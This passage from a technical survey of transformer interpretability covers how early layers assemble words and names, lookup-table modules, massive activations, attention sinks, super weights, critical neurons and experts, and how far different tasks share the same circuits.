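The same two steps appeared in twelve models from eight families, at varying depths. Models that encode position by rotating vectors inside attention, as Llama does, needed 1 to 5 layers. Models that add a learned position vector to the embedding, as GPT-2 does, needed 5 to 10. Across all twelve, the steps took up the first 6–30% of layers. Words split into three pieces took about three more layers than words split into two, and each further piece added less than one layer. All of these words also exist as single tokens, so words that the tokenizer always splits could behave differently.

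Early layers typically attend to nearby tokens, but this is not a strict rule. Lad and colleagues found that early heads direct a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than later heads do. Google DeepMind's interpretability team cut prompts down to their last five tokens and compared the residual stream at the final token with the one from the full prompt. The two were much more similar in early layers than in later ones, but never identical, and the similarity fell gradually over the first ten layers. With ten tokens of context, word fragments had almost the same vector after layer 0 as in the full prompt. Punctuation and common words such as "the" depended more on distant text. The team suggests that long-range processing can start earlier for these tokens because they don't need to be joined with their neighbors, and that some full stops act as attention sinks, tokens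 that receive much of the attention regardless of the text.

### From words to names: "Diana, Princess of Wales"

Names take longer because the model has to combine several words with their own meanings. *Patchscopes* (2024) traces this process in Vicuna 13B, a 40-layer model. The researchers ran the model on "Diana, Princess of Wales" and stored the stream at the last token, "Wales", after each of the first layers. They then gave the model a second prompt that listed three subjects with short descriptions and ended with the placeholder "x". They replaced the vector at "x" with the stored one, at the same layer, and let the model write a description. The second prompt doesn't mention Diana, so anything specific in the description must come from the stored vector.

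| Layer (counted from 1) | Description the model wrote | Part of the name it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom | Wales |
| 3 | A country in Europe | Wales |
| 4 | A title for queens and queens consort | Princess of Wales, as a title |
| 5 | A title for the wife of the Prince of Wales | Princess of Wales, as a title |
| 6 | Diana (1961–1997), first wife of Prince Charles | The whole name |

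The vector at "Wales" first represents the country, then the title, and finally, in the sixth layer, the person. At each step, it incorporates information from words further back.

A larger test used 400 names, half of them very well known and half obscure, and compared the model's descriptions with Wikipedia's. The overlap in wording increased over the first five layers and then slowly declined. The method could explain the decline even if the model doesn't lose the name. When the researchers insert a vector at a later layer, the earlier layers have already processed the placeholder "x", and traces of it can still affect the text the model generates. Obscure names scored much lower throughout, but it is hard to tell whether the model failed to combine the words of a name or combined them correctly and lacked information about the person.

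### Giving a model a table of short token sequences

If early layers spend much of their effort rebuilding common words and names, a model that could simply look them up should have more layers left for other work. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, tested this with a module called Engram. At each position, a fixed formula converts the last two and the last three tokens into row numbers in a large table. The model reads these rows, joins them into a vector $e_t$, and adds it to the stream $h_t$ through a gate:

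$$h_t \leftarrow h_t + \alpha_t W_V e_t, \qquad \alpha_t = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\bar h_t \cdot \overline{W_K e_t}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The bars mark rescaled vectors, $d$ is the stream's dimension, and $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices. The formula omits a small smoothing step. The gate $\alpha_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and is close to 0 when the stored vector doesn't fit the context, which also limits the harm when two token sequences happen to share a row.

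Cheng and colleagues trained two 30-layer models, each with 26.7 billion parameters, on the same 262 billion tokens. In one, they moved 5.7 billion parameters from the expert MLPs to Engram tables in layers 2 and 15, counting from 1. This model scored higher on the exam benchmark MMLU (60.4% against 57.4%), and its lead was larger on a set of reasoning tasks (55.9% against 50.9%).

At the last tokens of names, the vectors in layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those around layer 12 of the baseline. The researchers conclude that Engram makes the model effectively deeper. But Engram's lookup table should help most with names, so the seven-layer gap may not hold for other text.

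They also tried a single table at each layer of a smaller, 12-layer model. Loss was lowest with the table at layer 2 (1.770, compared with 1.808 without a table) and rose as the table moved deeper. Layer 1 was worse, probably because the gate needs one round of attention to determine whether a stored vector fits the context. Layer 2 here is layer 1 when counting from 0, the same layer in which Llama2-7B starts to join fragments.

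The Qwen team's results make that match weaker evidence. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* compares tables at seven depths between layers 1 and 25. All of them lowered the loss from 1.585 to between 1.541 and 1.544, and the table at layer 25 did as well as those at layers 1 and 2. Layer 2 had the best benchmark average, but no range of depths was consistently better. The early layers have already run by layer 25, so a table there can't reduce their work, and most of its benefit must come from something else.

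In *L3*, Tseng and De Sa (2026) also found that tables help at more than one depth. Their tables store vectors for single tokens, and the context determines how the model combines them. In a 28-layer model with tables after layers 4 and 16, the intermediate predictions moved sharply towards the final prediction right after each table, whereas in an ordinary model they approached it smoothly.

When Cheng and colleagues set Engram's output to zero in the trained model, the model kept 29–44% of its performance on factual questions but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text. The table therefore seems to mostly store facts about names, while the rest of the model can still process text without it. If the table had taken over all the joining of words, comprehension should have failed as well. As with other ablations, some of the loss may come from putting the model in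 a state unlike those it was trained in, rather than from missing facts.

At least two released models now use such tables. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has them in layers 2 and 15, and they make up 40% of the model's file size. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has them only in layer 2, where they hold 51 billion parameters. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) zeroed the tables in the DeepSeek model, and its accuracy on questions about little-known subjects fell by 36.8 percentage points, more than two thirds of its original accuracy. The answers were still well-formed but factually wrong.

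The gate values also support this. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", the gate was 0.035 at "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 at the three pieces of "Pianoplayers". The tables therefore contribute most for rare names, which makes them a possible place for edits but a poor example of a component that every task needs.

### Does the work have to happen early?

The evidence from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama comes from models that were already trained, and it doesn't show that only the first layers could turn tokens into words and names. In *Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) addressed this by training models from scratch with MLP blocks in different layers. They removed the blocks from some layers and enlarged those in the others to keep the total number of parameters the same.

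Models with MLP blocks only in the middle 70% of layers did better than standard ones. The average relative improvement over several tasks was 3.78% for a 12-layer model with 285 million parameters, 1.81% for a 24-layer model with 570 million, and 1.29% for a 40-layer model with 1.2 billion. In the 40-layer model, layers 0 to 5 have only attention, so layer 0 has no MLP block to extend the embedding.

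Placing the blocks in the middle layers has a modest and not entirely consistent advantage. At 1.2 billion parameters, placing them in the first 70% of layers also beat the standard design, by 0.69%. In a 40-layer model with 570 million parameters, placing them in the first 90% worked best, with an improvement of 3.41% compared with 3.36% for the middle 70%. Concentrating all the MLP capacity in 10–30% of the layers made nearly every result worse.

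These models kept their early attention heads, so they could still have gathered neighbouring tokens in the first layers and finished joining them in the first remaining MLP block. Ikeda and colleagues didn't examine where the joining took place. Ablating that MLP block would help to settle this. If the model then failed as badly as GPT-2 does without its first layer, that would suggest the block had taken over the joining.

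Either way, a model can depend heavily on an early block even though training could have put the same function elsewhere. The dependence is what matters when editing a finished model, because later layers have already learned to use that block's output.

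## The first token's special signal and single weights that the whole model needs

Early layers join word fragments in ways that depend on the text, but they also turn the vector at the first token into a huge signal that is nearly the same for every text. Many later attention heads use this signal. In some models, it depends on so few weights that setting a single weight, out of billions, to zero leaves the model unable to write a sensible sentence.

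### How the first token's vector grows

A *massive activation* is an extremely large value in a few coordinates of the residual stream, mostly at the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how it arises in Llama and Qwen models. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, so every head gives all of its attention to the token itself. The output of the attention heads then reduces to a multiplication by a fixed matrix:

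$$a_0 = W_{VO}\,x_0$$

Here $x_0$ is the rescaled stream at the first token, and $W_{VO}$ combines the heads' read and write matrices. The combined matrix is the same for every text and turns the first token's vector towards one direction, $s$.

An early MLP block then amplifies whatever lies along $s$. In Llama and Qwen models, two matrices read the block's input, and the block multiplies their results neuron by neuron before the down-projection. If both matrices respond to the same direction, the output grows with the square of the input. For an affected coordinate $k$ of the stream, the block adds approximately

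$$m_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s \cdot x)^2$$

where $\lambda_k$ is unusually large for a few coordinates. An input that points twice as strongly along $s$ produces four times the output. The affected coordinates share nearly the same $s$, so they spike together and in almost fixed proportions. Most other tokens have almost nothing along $s$, so the block does little to them.

The first token's massive activation depends on its position rather than on which token it is. Sun and colleagues put each of Llama 2 7B's 32,000 vocabulary entries in first place, and 31,887 of them produced a massive activation. The share was above 98% in all seven models they tested. Most of the exceptions were rare characters whose embeddings had barely changed during training.

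The layer where this happens varies by model. It is layer 1 of 32 in Llama 2 7B, layer 3 of 40 in Llama 2 13B, layers 3 and 4 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, and layer 6 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, place it at layer 7 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. They found that the MLP block produces most of the spike, but that the rescaling step before it also magnifies the first token more than the others. In all of these models, the spike appears within the first fifth of the layers or right at the edge of it. Later layers leave the spike almost unchanged until one or a few late blocks add the opposite values and cancel it. In Llama 2 7B, the MLP block in layer 30 does this.

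Periods and newlines can also produce massive activations. Their embeddings line up with the learned factors in the rescaling step, which makes them unusually large. At their positions, many early heads then attend mostly to the token itself, whatever came before it. This recreates the first token's situation, so the same fixed matrix and MLP block produce a massive activation there too.

### How later heads use it

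Before each group of attention heads, the model rescales the stream to a standard length:

$$\tilde h = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Llama 2 7B has $d$ = 4,096 coordinates. As an invented example, suppose one coordinate is 1,000 and all the others are about 1. After rescaling, the large one is about 64 and the others are about 0.06, so almost nothing remains of the word at that position. The attention heads therefore receive nearly the same vector for every token with a massive activation. The first token's vector also differs from almost every other vector in the text, which matters for edits whose subject comes first in the prompt.

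A head's attention is set by comparing a vector from the current token, the query, with a vector from each available token, the attention key. The first token's attention key is nearly constant. In heads whose queries lie close to this key, the first token gets a large share of the attention from every position and is called an *attention sink*. In other heads, the queries lie no closer to this key than to others, and attention depends on the content of the text. Shi and colleagues found that sinks appear in the layer right after the massive activation.

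Some sinks form deeper in the model. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes MLP blocks in middle layers that turn other tokens' vectors towards the first token's. These tokens then act as sinks for a limited number of layers, around the depth where the first token starts to draw less attention.

### What the sink may be for

One common explanation for attention sinks is that the softmax function makes each head's attention weights add up to one, so a head must attend to something even when no token is relevant. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) traces this explanation to the researchers who first described sinks. Heads carry only a very small vector from the first token, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the residual stream. The sink would then let a head have almost no effect when no token is relevant.

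A related view is that sinks limit mixing. Each round of attention blends the tokens' vectors, and many rounds could make them too similar to tell apart. This view is compatible with the off-switch explanation, since a head that attends to the first token blends very little.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) contrasts the first account with a rival one, in which the sink stores information for the model to retrieve later. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites similar claims about models that process images and text, where the sink may encode global information about the input. In an ordinary language model, the first token can't receive information from later tokens, so it can't store a summary of them. The storage account is more plausible for sinks later in the text, such as those at periods.

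Sun and colleagues tested some of these ideas by training 7-billion-parameter models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, with one change to the design or training per model. The sink ratio measures how many heads have a strong sink.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| A gate on each head that depends on the current stream | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
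| A gate on each head with a fixed setting | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Squashing each coordinate separately instead of rescaling the whole vector | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

When a head has a gate that can switch it off depending on the text, sinks nearly disappear and perplexity stays the same. A fixed gate, which can't switch a head off for some tokens and on for others, leaves most sinks in place. This is good evidence that sinks act as off switches for heads. Sinks also become much rarer when training leaves out predictions from short contexts. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough.

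Giving the model a separate place to send unwanted attention has worked less well. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) tested a learned sink that isn't a token. It absorbed much of the attention in some heads, but the first token remained the main sink in others, and the final design omits the feature. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) reports that the first token in DeepSeek-V4 can still receive substantial attention despite a built-in sink. The first token may do more than serve as an off switch, or it may simply be a convenient one for the model to learn.

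### Removing the signal

Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, tested the chain in LLaMA3 8B by zeroing the layer 0 MLP block's output only at the first token. Normally, the first token receives at least 30% of the attention on average in 85–100% of the heads in a layer. After the ablation, the share of heads meeting that threshold was zero in every layer. The first token's vector stayed at most twice as long as the other tokens' vectors, instead of growing to at least a hundred times their length.

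Zeroing the whole block would come close to deleting the input words, but this test avoids that by leaving every other token alone. Mean ablation would have missed the effect because the signal is nearly the same in every text. But the result is about attention patterns and doesn't by itself show that the model's answers get worse.

In Pythia 410M and Qwen2 7B, the massive activation builds up in several stages. Removing one layer's contribution only weakened the activation's effect on the residual stream, and the researchers had to ablate all the stages to eliminate it.

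GPT-2 arrives at a sink in a different way. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, studied GPT-2 small. Its heads add a learned constant, the query bias $b_Q$, to every query. Each token $j$ therefore gets a bonus that doesn't depend on which token is attending:

$$\Delta_j = b_Q \cdot (x_j W_K)$$

Here $W_K$ is the matrix that produces the attention keys. The MLP block in layer 0 turns the first token's learned position vector into massive activations. These occur in the few coordinates that $\Delta_j$ responds to most strongly, so the first token gets by far the largest bonus.

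The researchers tested the model on 300 passages of prose, mathematics and code, each 40 tokens long, disabling each part of this circuit in turn. In layers 3 to 10 of the intact model, an average of 56.3% of the attention from tokens in the second half of a passage went to the first token.

| Intervention | Attention to the first token, compared with the intact model |
|---|---|
| Set the query bias to zero | 44.7% |
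| Give the first token the second token's position vector | 3.0% |
| Remove all position vectors | 17.5% |
| Swap the position signals of the first two tokens after the layer 0 MLP block has processed them | 6.2% |
| Swap the unprocessed position vectors at the same point | 99.0% |
| Zero the first token's word embedding | 99.7% |
| Skip every MLP block | 50.3% |
| Zero the three parts of $W_K$ that read the massive activation | 65.2% |
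| Zero three random parts of $W_K$ | 100.0% |

The two swaps are the most informative interventions. They show that later layers respond to the layer 0 MLP block's output for the position vector, not to the vector itself, and that moving this output to another token moves the sink to that token. Skipping every MLP block is a weaker test of layer 0 because it also removes the eleven later blocks. Several interventions weakened the sink but left at least half of it.

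Llama models have strong sinks without a query bias or learned position vectors. Ran-Milo and colleagues conclude that no part of the GPT-2 circuit is necessary for sinks in general. The training experiments also support this conclusion, because the model with separately squashed coordinates had more sinks than the standard model and almost no massive activation. Models can learn different mechanisms for producing sinks during training, but a trained model has only the mechanisms it learned. LLaMA3 8B, for example, lost all its sinks when its massive activation disappeared.

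### One weight in Llama-7B

A *super weight* is a single parameter whose removal destroys a model's ability to produce text. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, found one in Llama-7B, in the down-projection of layer 2. The down-projection computes each coordinate $j$ of the MLP block's output by multiplying every neuron's activation $X_k$ by a weight and adding up the results:

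$$Y_j = \sum_k W_{jk} X_k$$

If one neuron's activation and the weight it meets are both exceptionally large, their product dominates the sum:

$$Y_j \approx W_{jk} X_k$$

This makes a super weight easy to find with a single prompt. The researchers ran the model once and recorded the largest value going into and coming out of each layer's down-projection. In Llama-7B, both spiked in layer 2, the input at neuron 7003 and the output at coordinate 3968, so the weight connecting them was the candidate. They then set it to zero and repeated the search until no large spikes remained.

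| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other outlier weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

The comparison with 7,000 other weights is a demanding control because some of them are larger than the super weight. The super weight would count as a general-purpose component if it were not just a single weight. The damage varied by task, with accuracy falling from 73.5% to 0.5% at predicting the last word of a passage and from 78.7% to 59.9% on questions about everyday physics, where guessing would give 50%.

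Zeroing the super weight reduced the massive activation by 75%. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B, Yu and colleagues, using a different method, found the super weights in the same MLP blocks where Sun and colleagues had found the massive activation beginning. But restoring the massive activation by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, and perplexity stayed above 700. The super weight also acts at all the other tokens, which seems to account for much of the damage.

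Removing the super weight shifts the model's predictions toward very common words and punctuation. Given "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with 81.4% probability. Without the weight, the top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

Yu and colleagues write that super weights are always in an early layer, but their table doesn't fully support this. It lists 21 super weights in nine models, and 19 are in the first fifth of the layers. The other two are in OLMo-7B, in layers 7 and 24 of 32. Apple, where most of the researchers worked, later published a summary that uses the word "typically" instead. All four of OLMo-7B's super weights write to the same coordinate of the residual stream, so the one in layer 24 may help maintain or cancel a spike that began in an earlier layer.

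### Repairing the damage in OLMo-1B

OLMo-1B has two super weights, both in layer 1. In an informal experiment, an independent researcher set one of them to zero, and perplexity rose from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then froze the model and trained a small correction to one row of the damaged down-projection to match the original model's predictions. That row contains all the weights that write to the same coordinate as the zeroed weight.

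After 400 training steps, perplexity had fallen to 25.2, and the patch had undone about 93% of the damage as measured by loss (the logarithm of perplexity). The patch compensated for the missing number rather than restoring it. The correction had little in common with the original row (a cosine similarity of 0.13) and was nearly three times as long. It was also spread over many weights, and when the researcher kept only its 16 largest entries, the model got much worse again.

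This suggests that the model depends more on having a suitable value at that coordinate than on the particular weight that supplies it. The evidence comes from one model and a small sample of text, and it's unclear whether the patch restored the massive activation or compensated in some other way.

### Collapse from a few neurons

Larger models can be equally fragile. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) searched for critical neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They added random noise to the embeddings of a short text 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activations changed. Then they switched neurons off in that order until perplexity was at least ten times its original value. Most of the critical neurons were outputs of down-projections, and switching off one of these removes one coordinate of an MLP block's output.

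Disabling three neurons in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct raised perplexity from 10.2 to about 22,400 and reduced accuracy to zero on all seven benchmarks tested. The increase of 20 orders of magnitude that the paper's summary mentions alongside this model actually occurred in Gemma-7B, where perplexity rose from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. Other models were much harder to break. In Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, perplexity stayed below the threshold with 44 neurons disabled and rose to 101 with the 45th.

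Testing one neuron at a time would have missed the four critical neurons in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, because perplexity rises sharply only when all four are removed. The model's perplexity was 17.9 at the start. It stayed below 18.5 with any one of the four removed and below 25 with any three removed, but rose to almost 1.6 million with all four removed.

These four neurons may be closely related to super weights. Su, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models*, list four super weights in Llama-3.2-1B, all in the down-projection of layer 1. All four weights take input from the same hidden neuron, and each writes to a different coordinate. Switching off the four outputs they write to could therefore have the same effect as deleting the weights.

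Qin and colleagues found that critical neurons cluster in the outer layers, meaning both the first and the last ones, so their result does not support a concentration in the early layers alone.

They also tried weakening the neurons instead of removing them, which is closer to what an edit does. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a perplexity of 5.54 with its seven critical neurons unchanged, 6.09 with them at half strength, and 2,194 with them at 30% strength. Increasing them to five times their normal strength raised perplexity to 1,296. The model still works after a moderate change to the components it depends on most, but fails after a somewhat larger one.

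### Are mixture-of-experts models less fragile?

Mixture-of-experts models, such as DeepSeek-V4, use only a few of their small expert MLPs for each token. Su and colleagues found that such models can still be extremely dependent on a few experts. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, three of the 6,144 experts, in layers 1, 2 and 3, create the model's massive activations. The router strongly favours these three for the first token.

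Removing the three experts raised perplexity from 8.7 to 59.9 and reduced attention to the first token by about 90%. In the model's reasoning mode, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems fell from 88% to 1.4%, and the model repeated itself until it ran out of space. Removing three random experts from the same layers had almost no effect. Removing three experts in the last layer that also produce very large outputs had almost no effect either, so large values alone don't make an expert essential. Zeroing one weight in each of the three critical experts was enough to make the model repeat itself.

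Perplexity rose less in the other mixture-of-experts models. Removing Mixtral 8x7B's one critical expert, in layer 1, raised it from 3.84 to only 6.23. But a small rise in perplexity can accompany serious damage. In DeepSeek-R1, removing ten critical experts raised perplexity only from 3.33 to 5.18, while accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 97.6% to 4%. Those ten experts are in layers 8 to 35 of 61, so most are well beyond the early layers.

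In the company blog post *Language models are getting harder to kill*, Wesel (2025) reports that several mixture-of-experts models still wrote coherent text after their candidate super weights were removed, with Qwen3 the only exception. Wesel suggests that training methods that balance the load across experts prevent any one weight from becoming essential, but doesn't test this. The search may also have missed the weights that mattered, since large spikes often remained after the candidates were removed.

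*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed up to seven of the experts active at a given token in OLMoE, a 16-layer model. This raised the loss by only 0.03 in layer 0, compared with 0.43 in layer 15, the last layer. The small effect in layer 0 may not contradict the idea that early experts are critical, because the test averaged over 500 positions in ordinary text, and few of these can have been first tokens, where the critical experts in Qwen3 have their effect.

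## Whether different tasks rely on the same components, and how early those lie

Researchers looking for super weights start from one component and measure which abilities the model loses without it. In circuit studies, researchers instead start from several tasks, find the components behind each one, and compare the lists. If unrelated tasks use the same attention heads and MLP blocks, an edit made for one task could disturb the others.

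### From names to colours in GPT-2 Medium

If a model had a separate circuit for every task, the full set of circuits would be as hard to understand as the model itself. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested this possibility on two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers. The first was indirect object identification (IOI), the name-completion task. In the second, Colored Objects, the prompt describes a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model has to give the pencil's colour.

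They traced both circuits with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes only what one component passes to another. In both tasks, heads such as 6.4 and 9.3 detect that a word has occurred before, and mover heads such as 15.14 and 16.15 copy a word from the prompt into the prediction. Between these steps, the IOI circuit uses three inhibition heads (12.3, 13.4 and 13.13) to steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while the Colored Objects circuit uses three other heads to carry information about the object in question to the last token. Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) are in both.

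Different tasks don't always use the same components. Merullo and colleagues point out that, in GPT-2 small, the circuit for choosing a later year shares essentially no attention heads with the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI).

The researchers also tried to repair the colour circuit using what they knew about the IOI circuit. GPT-2 Medium always named one of the three colours in the question, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. Its three inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. The researchers forced these heads to attend to the two wrong colours, and did the same with a fourth head that lowers the score of whatever it attends to. Accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes, and the mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the IOI circuit would predict. The result shows that the connection between inhibition heads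 and mover heads works for colours as well as for names, but not that the model could have identified the wrong colours itself, since the researchers specified them.

The heads that Merullo and colleagues name are in layers 6 to 19, outside the first fifth of the model. But the researchers patched only attention heads, so their 78% figure doesn't measure whether the tasks share MLP blocks, early or late.

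### Numerals, number words and months

Lan and colleagues chose tasks that are much more alike. GPT-2 small had to continue a series of numerals, number words or months. They replaced each component's output with its average on prompts with scrambled series, and measured how much the right answer's lead over the previous member of the series shrank. They did this both in the circuit alone and in the full model.

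| Ablated component | What else was running | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 0.1 | Only the circuit | −44% | −79% | −52% |
| Head 0.1 | Full model | −5% | −92% | −30% |
| Head 4.4 | Full model | −13% | −52% | −54% |
| Head 7.11 | Full model | −47% | −62% | −47% |
| Head 9.1 | Full model | −9% | −30% | −44% |
| MLP block in layer 0 | Full model | −63% | −96% | −85% |
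| MLP block in layer 9 | Full model | −71% | −84% | −84% |

Ablating the layer 9 MLP block causes a large loss, given as more than 90% in their main text but 71–84% in their detailed results. On most samples, the model's intermediate prediction changes at this block from the last member of the series to the next one.

Head 0.1 matters much less for numerals when the rest of the model is running, perhaps because other paths through the full model can compensate. It seems to respond to repeated tokens in general rather than to counting specifically, and the prompts repeat phrases such as "born in". It also belongs to the IOI circuit, unlike the main counting heads (1.5, 4.4, 7.11 and 9.1).

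The IOI circuit includes all twelve MLP blocks and head 0.1, but when Lan and colleagues ran it alone on the three series tasks, it favoured repeating the last member of the series over giving the next one. A task can therefore depend on widely used components and still need its own heads.

Llama-2-7B has 1,024 attention heads. Ablating the 80 to 90 heads in any one of the three series circuits made the model fail at 92–100% of two-digit additions and subtractions, compared with 20–33% when 100 random heads were ablated. Lan and colleagues take this as a sign that counting and arithmetic share circuits. But every task in this comparison involves numbers or order, so the result doesn't show whether the model needs these heads only for such tasks or for all text.

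Lan and colleagues also argue that knowing about shared circuits makes editing safer. A developer with a map of them could predict which other tasks to recheck after an edit, or edit a part that only the target task uses. However, they didn't edit any models, and they leave the relationship between shared circuits and editing damage to future work. The map would also be useful only if some tasks had different main components from others. Otherwise, a developer would have to recheck every task after every edit.

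### Six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani tested whether circuits are specific to particular tasks, using six tasks with less in common. The tasks were adding two-digit numbers, evaluating logical expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, answering multiple-choice questions about an object's colour, and answering two sets of school science questions, one easier and one harder. They found each task's circuit twice, once with each of two gradient-based methods, EAP-IG and RelP.

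For circuits made of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, ablating a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit. The difference averaged 0.7 percentage points with components selected by EAP-IG and 5.4 points with RelP. For circuits made of individual MLP neurons, the differences were 29.4 points with EAP-IG and 26.8 points with RelP.

| Specificity gap in percentage points | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
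|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.4 | 13.1 | 26.0 | 17.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B Instruct | 1.1 | 13.7 | 31.4 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.6 | 0.1 | 19.9 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | 0.2 | 1.1 | 26.4 | 27.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.7 | −1.0 | 43.5 | 36.7 |
| Average | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The two Gemma models account for nearly all of RelP's average gap for components. RelP's component circuits were also barely more important than random sets of the same size (an average necessity of 0.11, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG), so their small gap is weaker evidence that tasks share components.

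The gap in the EAP-IG result might be small partly because ablating dozens of components at once pushes accuracy to its minimum, whichever circuit they came from. That could happen even if the tasks shared little, but it can't be the full explanation, because ablating random sets did much less damage.

To locate the damage, Li and Subramani kept only the components that appeared in the circuit for every prompt of a task. They split each pair of task circuits into a shared core and the parts exclusive to each task. Ablating the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. For most tasks, removing the exclusive parts hurt other tasks about as much or more, so those parts were not really specific. Addition was the exception, since removing its exclusive parts eliminated 95% of its accuracy, compared with 25% for the other tasks.

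All six EAP-IG circuits in Llama-3.2-3B share 17 components, including 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks but only three of its 672 attention heads. EAP-IG's tendency to select MLP blocks doesn't by itself explain this overlap. Each circuit contains between 16 and 28 MLP blocks, and if these were chosen at random, only about three would be expected to appear in all six.

The three shared heads attend to different parts of the text. Head 4.10 is an attention sink, giving 76% of its attention to the marker that opens the text. Head 15.18 gives 74% of its attention to the body of the prompt, often to the tokens that matter most, such as digits in addition and names in IOI. Head 9.21 divides its attention almost evenly between the opening marker and the body. Only head 4.10 is in the first fifth of the model's 28 layers.

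Some of the overlap in the Gemma models results from how the circuits are built. Gemma 2 2B's EAP-IG circuits include most of its 26 MLP blocks, and any two sets of 22 blocks chosen from 26 must share at least 18, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.69. High overlap in these models is therefore weak evidence about the tasks.

### Neurons and features

Circuits of neurons are more specific to a task but less consistent across its prompts. With EAP-IG, 88.6% of a typical prompt's high-scoring components belonged to the task's circuit, meaning that other prompts of the task mostly shared them. For neurons, the figure was only 3.9%. Ablating the IOI neuron circuit left accuracy on IOI unchanged.

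A neuron may not be the right unit to study, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore also use *sparse autoencoders*, separate networks trained to rewrite the residual stream as a combination of a few active *features* from a large dictionary. Ideally, each feature stands for one thing, such as a country or a programming language. Li and Subramani repeated their tests on Gemma 2 2B with 425,984 such features.

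| Gemma 2 2B, EAP-IG | Components | Neurons | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity gap, as a share of original accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |
| Average share of a prompt's circuit found in the task's circuit | at least 91% on every task | 9.4% | 17.3% |

The features were therefore about as specific as neurons and only slightly more consistent, mostly because of the addition task. But their circuits were about ten times smaller, averaging 226 features compared with 2,242 neurons. On IOI, ablating the features that most prompts shared had no effect, but ablating each prompt's own top features greatly reduced the probability of the right name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name vary from prompt to prompt.

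Even at this finer scale, ablating another task's circuit of neurons or features reduced accuracy on addition, the colour question and the science questions by 26–31% of its original value.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, found cleaner separation in the same model. They linked features in neighbouring layers that were active on the same tokens. The resulting groups stand for a concept such as China or a relation such as "capital city". Before any ablation, the model answered every question correctly in three tasks: facts about countries, translating words, and changing verbs (into the past tense, for example). Ablating the groups for country facts left accuracy at 93% on translation and 100% on verbs. Ablating the translation groups left the other two tasks at 100%. The verb groups were much less specific,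 and ablating them reduced accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translation.

The way Deng and colleagues selected features partly explains this result. Before forming the groups, they discarded every feature that is active on more than 1% of tokens in ordinary text, which would probably have removed any feature that nearly every task uses. In preliminary experiments, ablating frequently active features made the model's output incoherent. The study therefore shows that a model has parts that can be removed with little effect on other tasks, but it doesn't show that the model lacks general-purpose parts.

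### Early layers or the whole depth?

If different tasks mainly share the work of turning tokens into words and names, their circuits should overlap in the first layers and separate afterwards. Hanna and colleagues tested this prediction in Llama-3 8B, Gemma-2 2B, Qwen-2 7B, Mistral-v0.3 7B and OLMo 7B. Five of their ten tasks concern the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The other five require following a situation, recalling facts or comparing numbers. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections between components that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance.

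Contrary to the prediction, every circuit included every MLP block, and the connections shared by all the circuits ran through the full depth of the models. Hanna and colleagues describe an "MLP backbone" and reject the idea that the shared part is confined to early layers.

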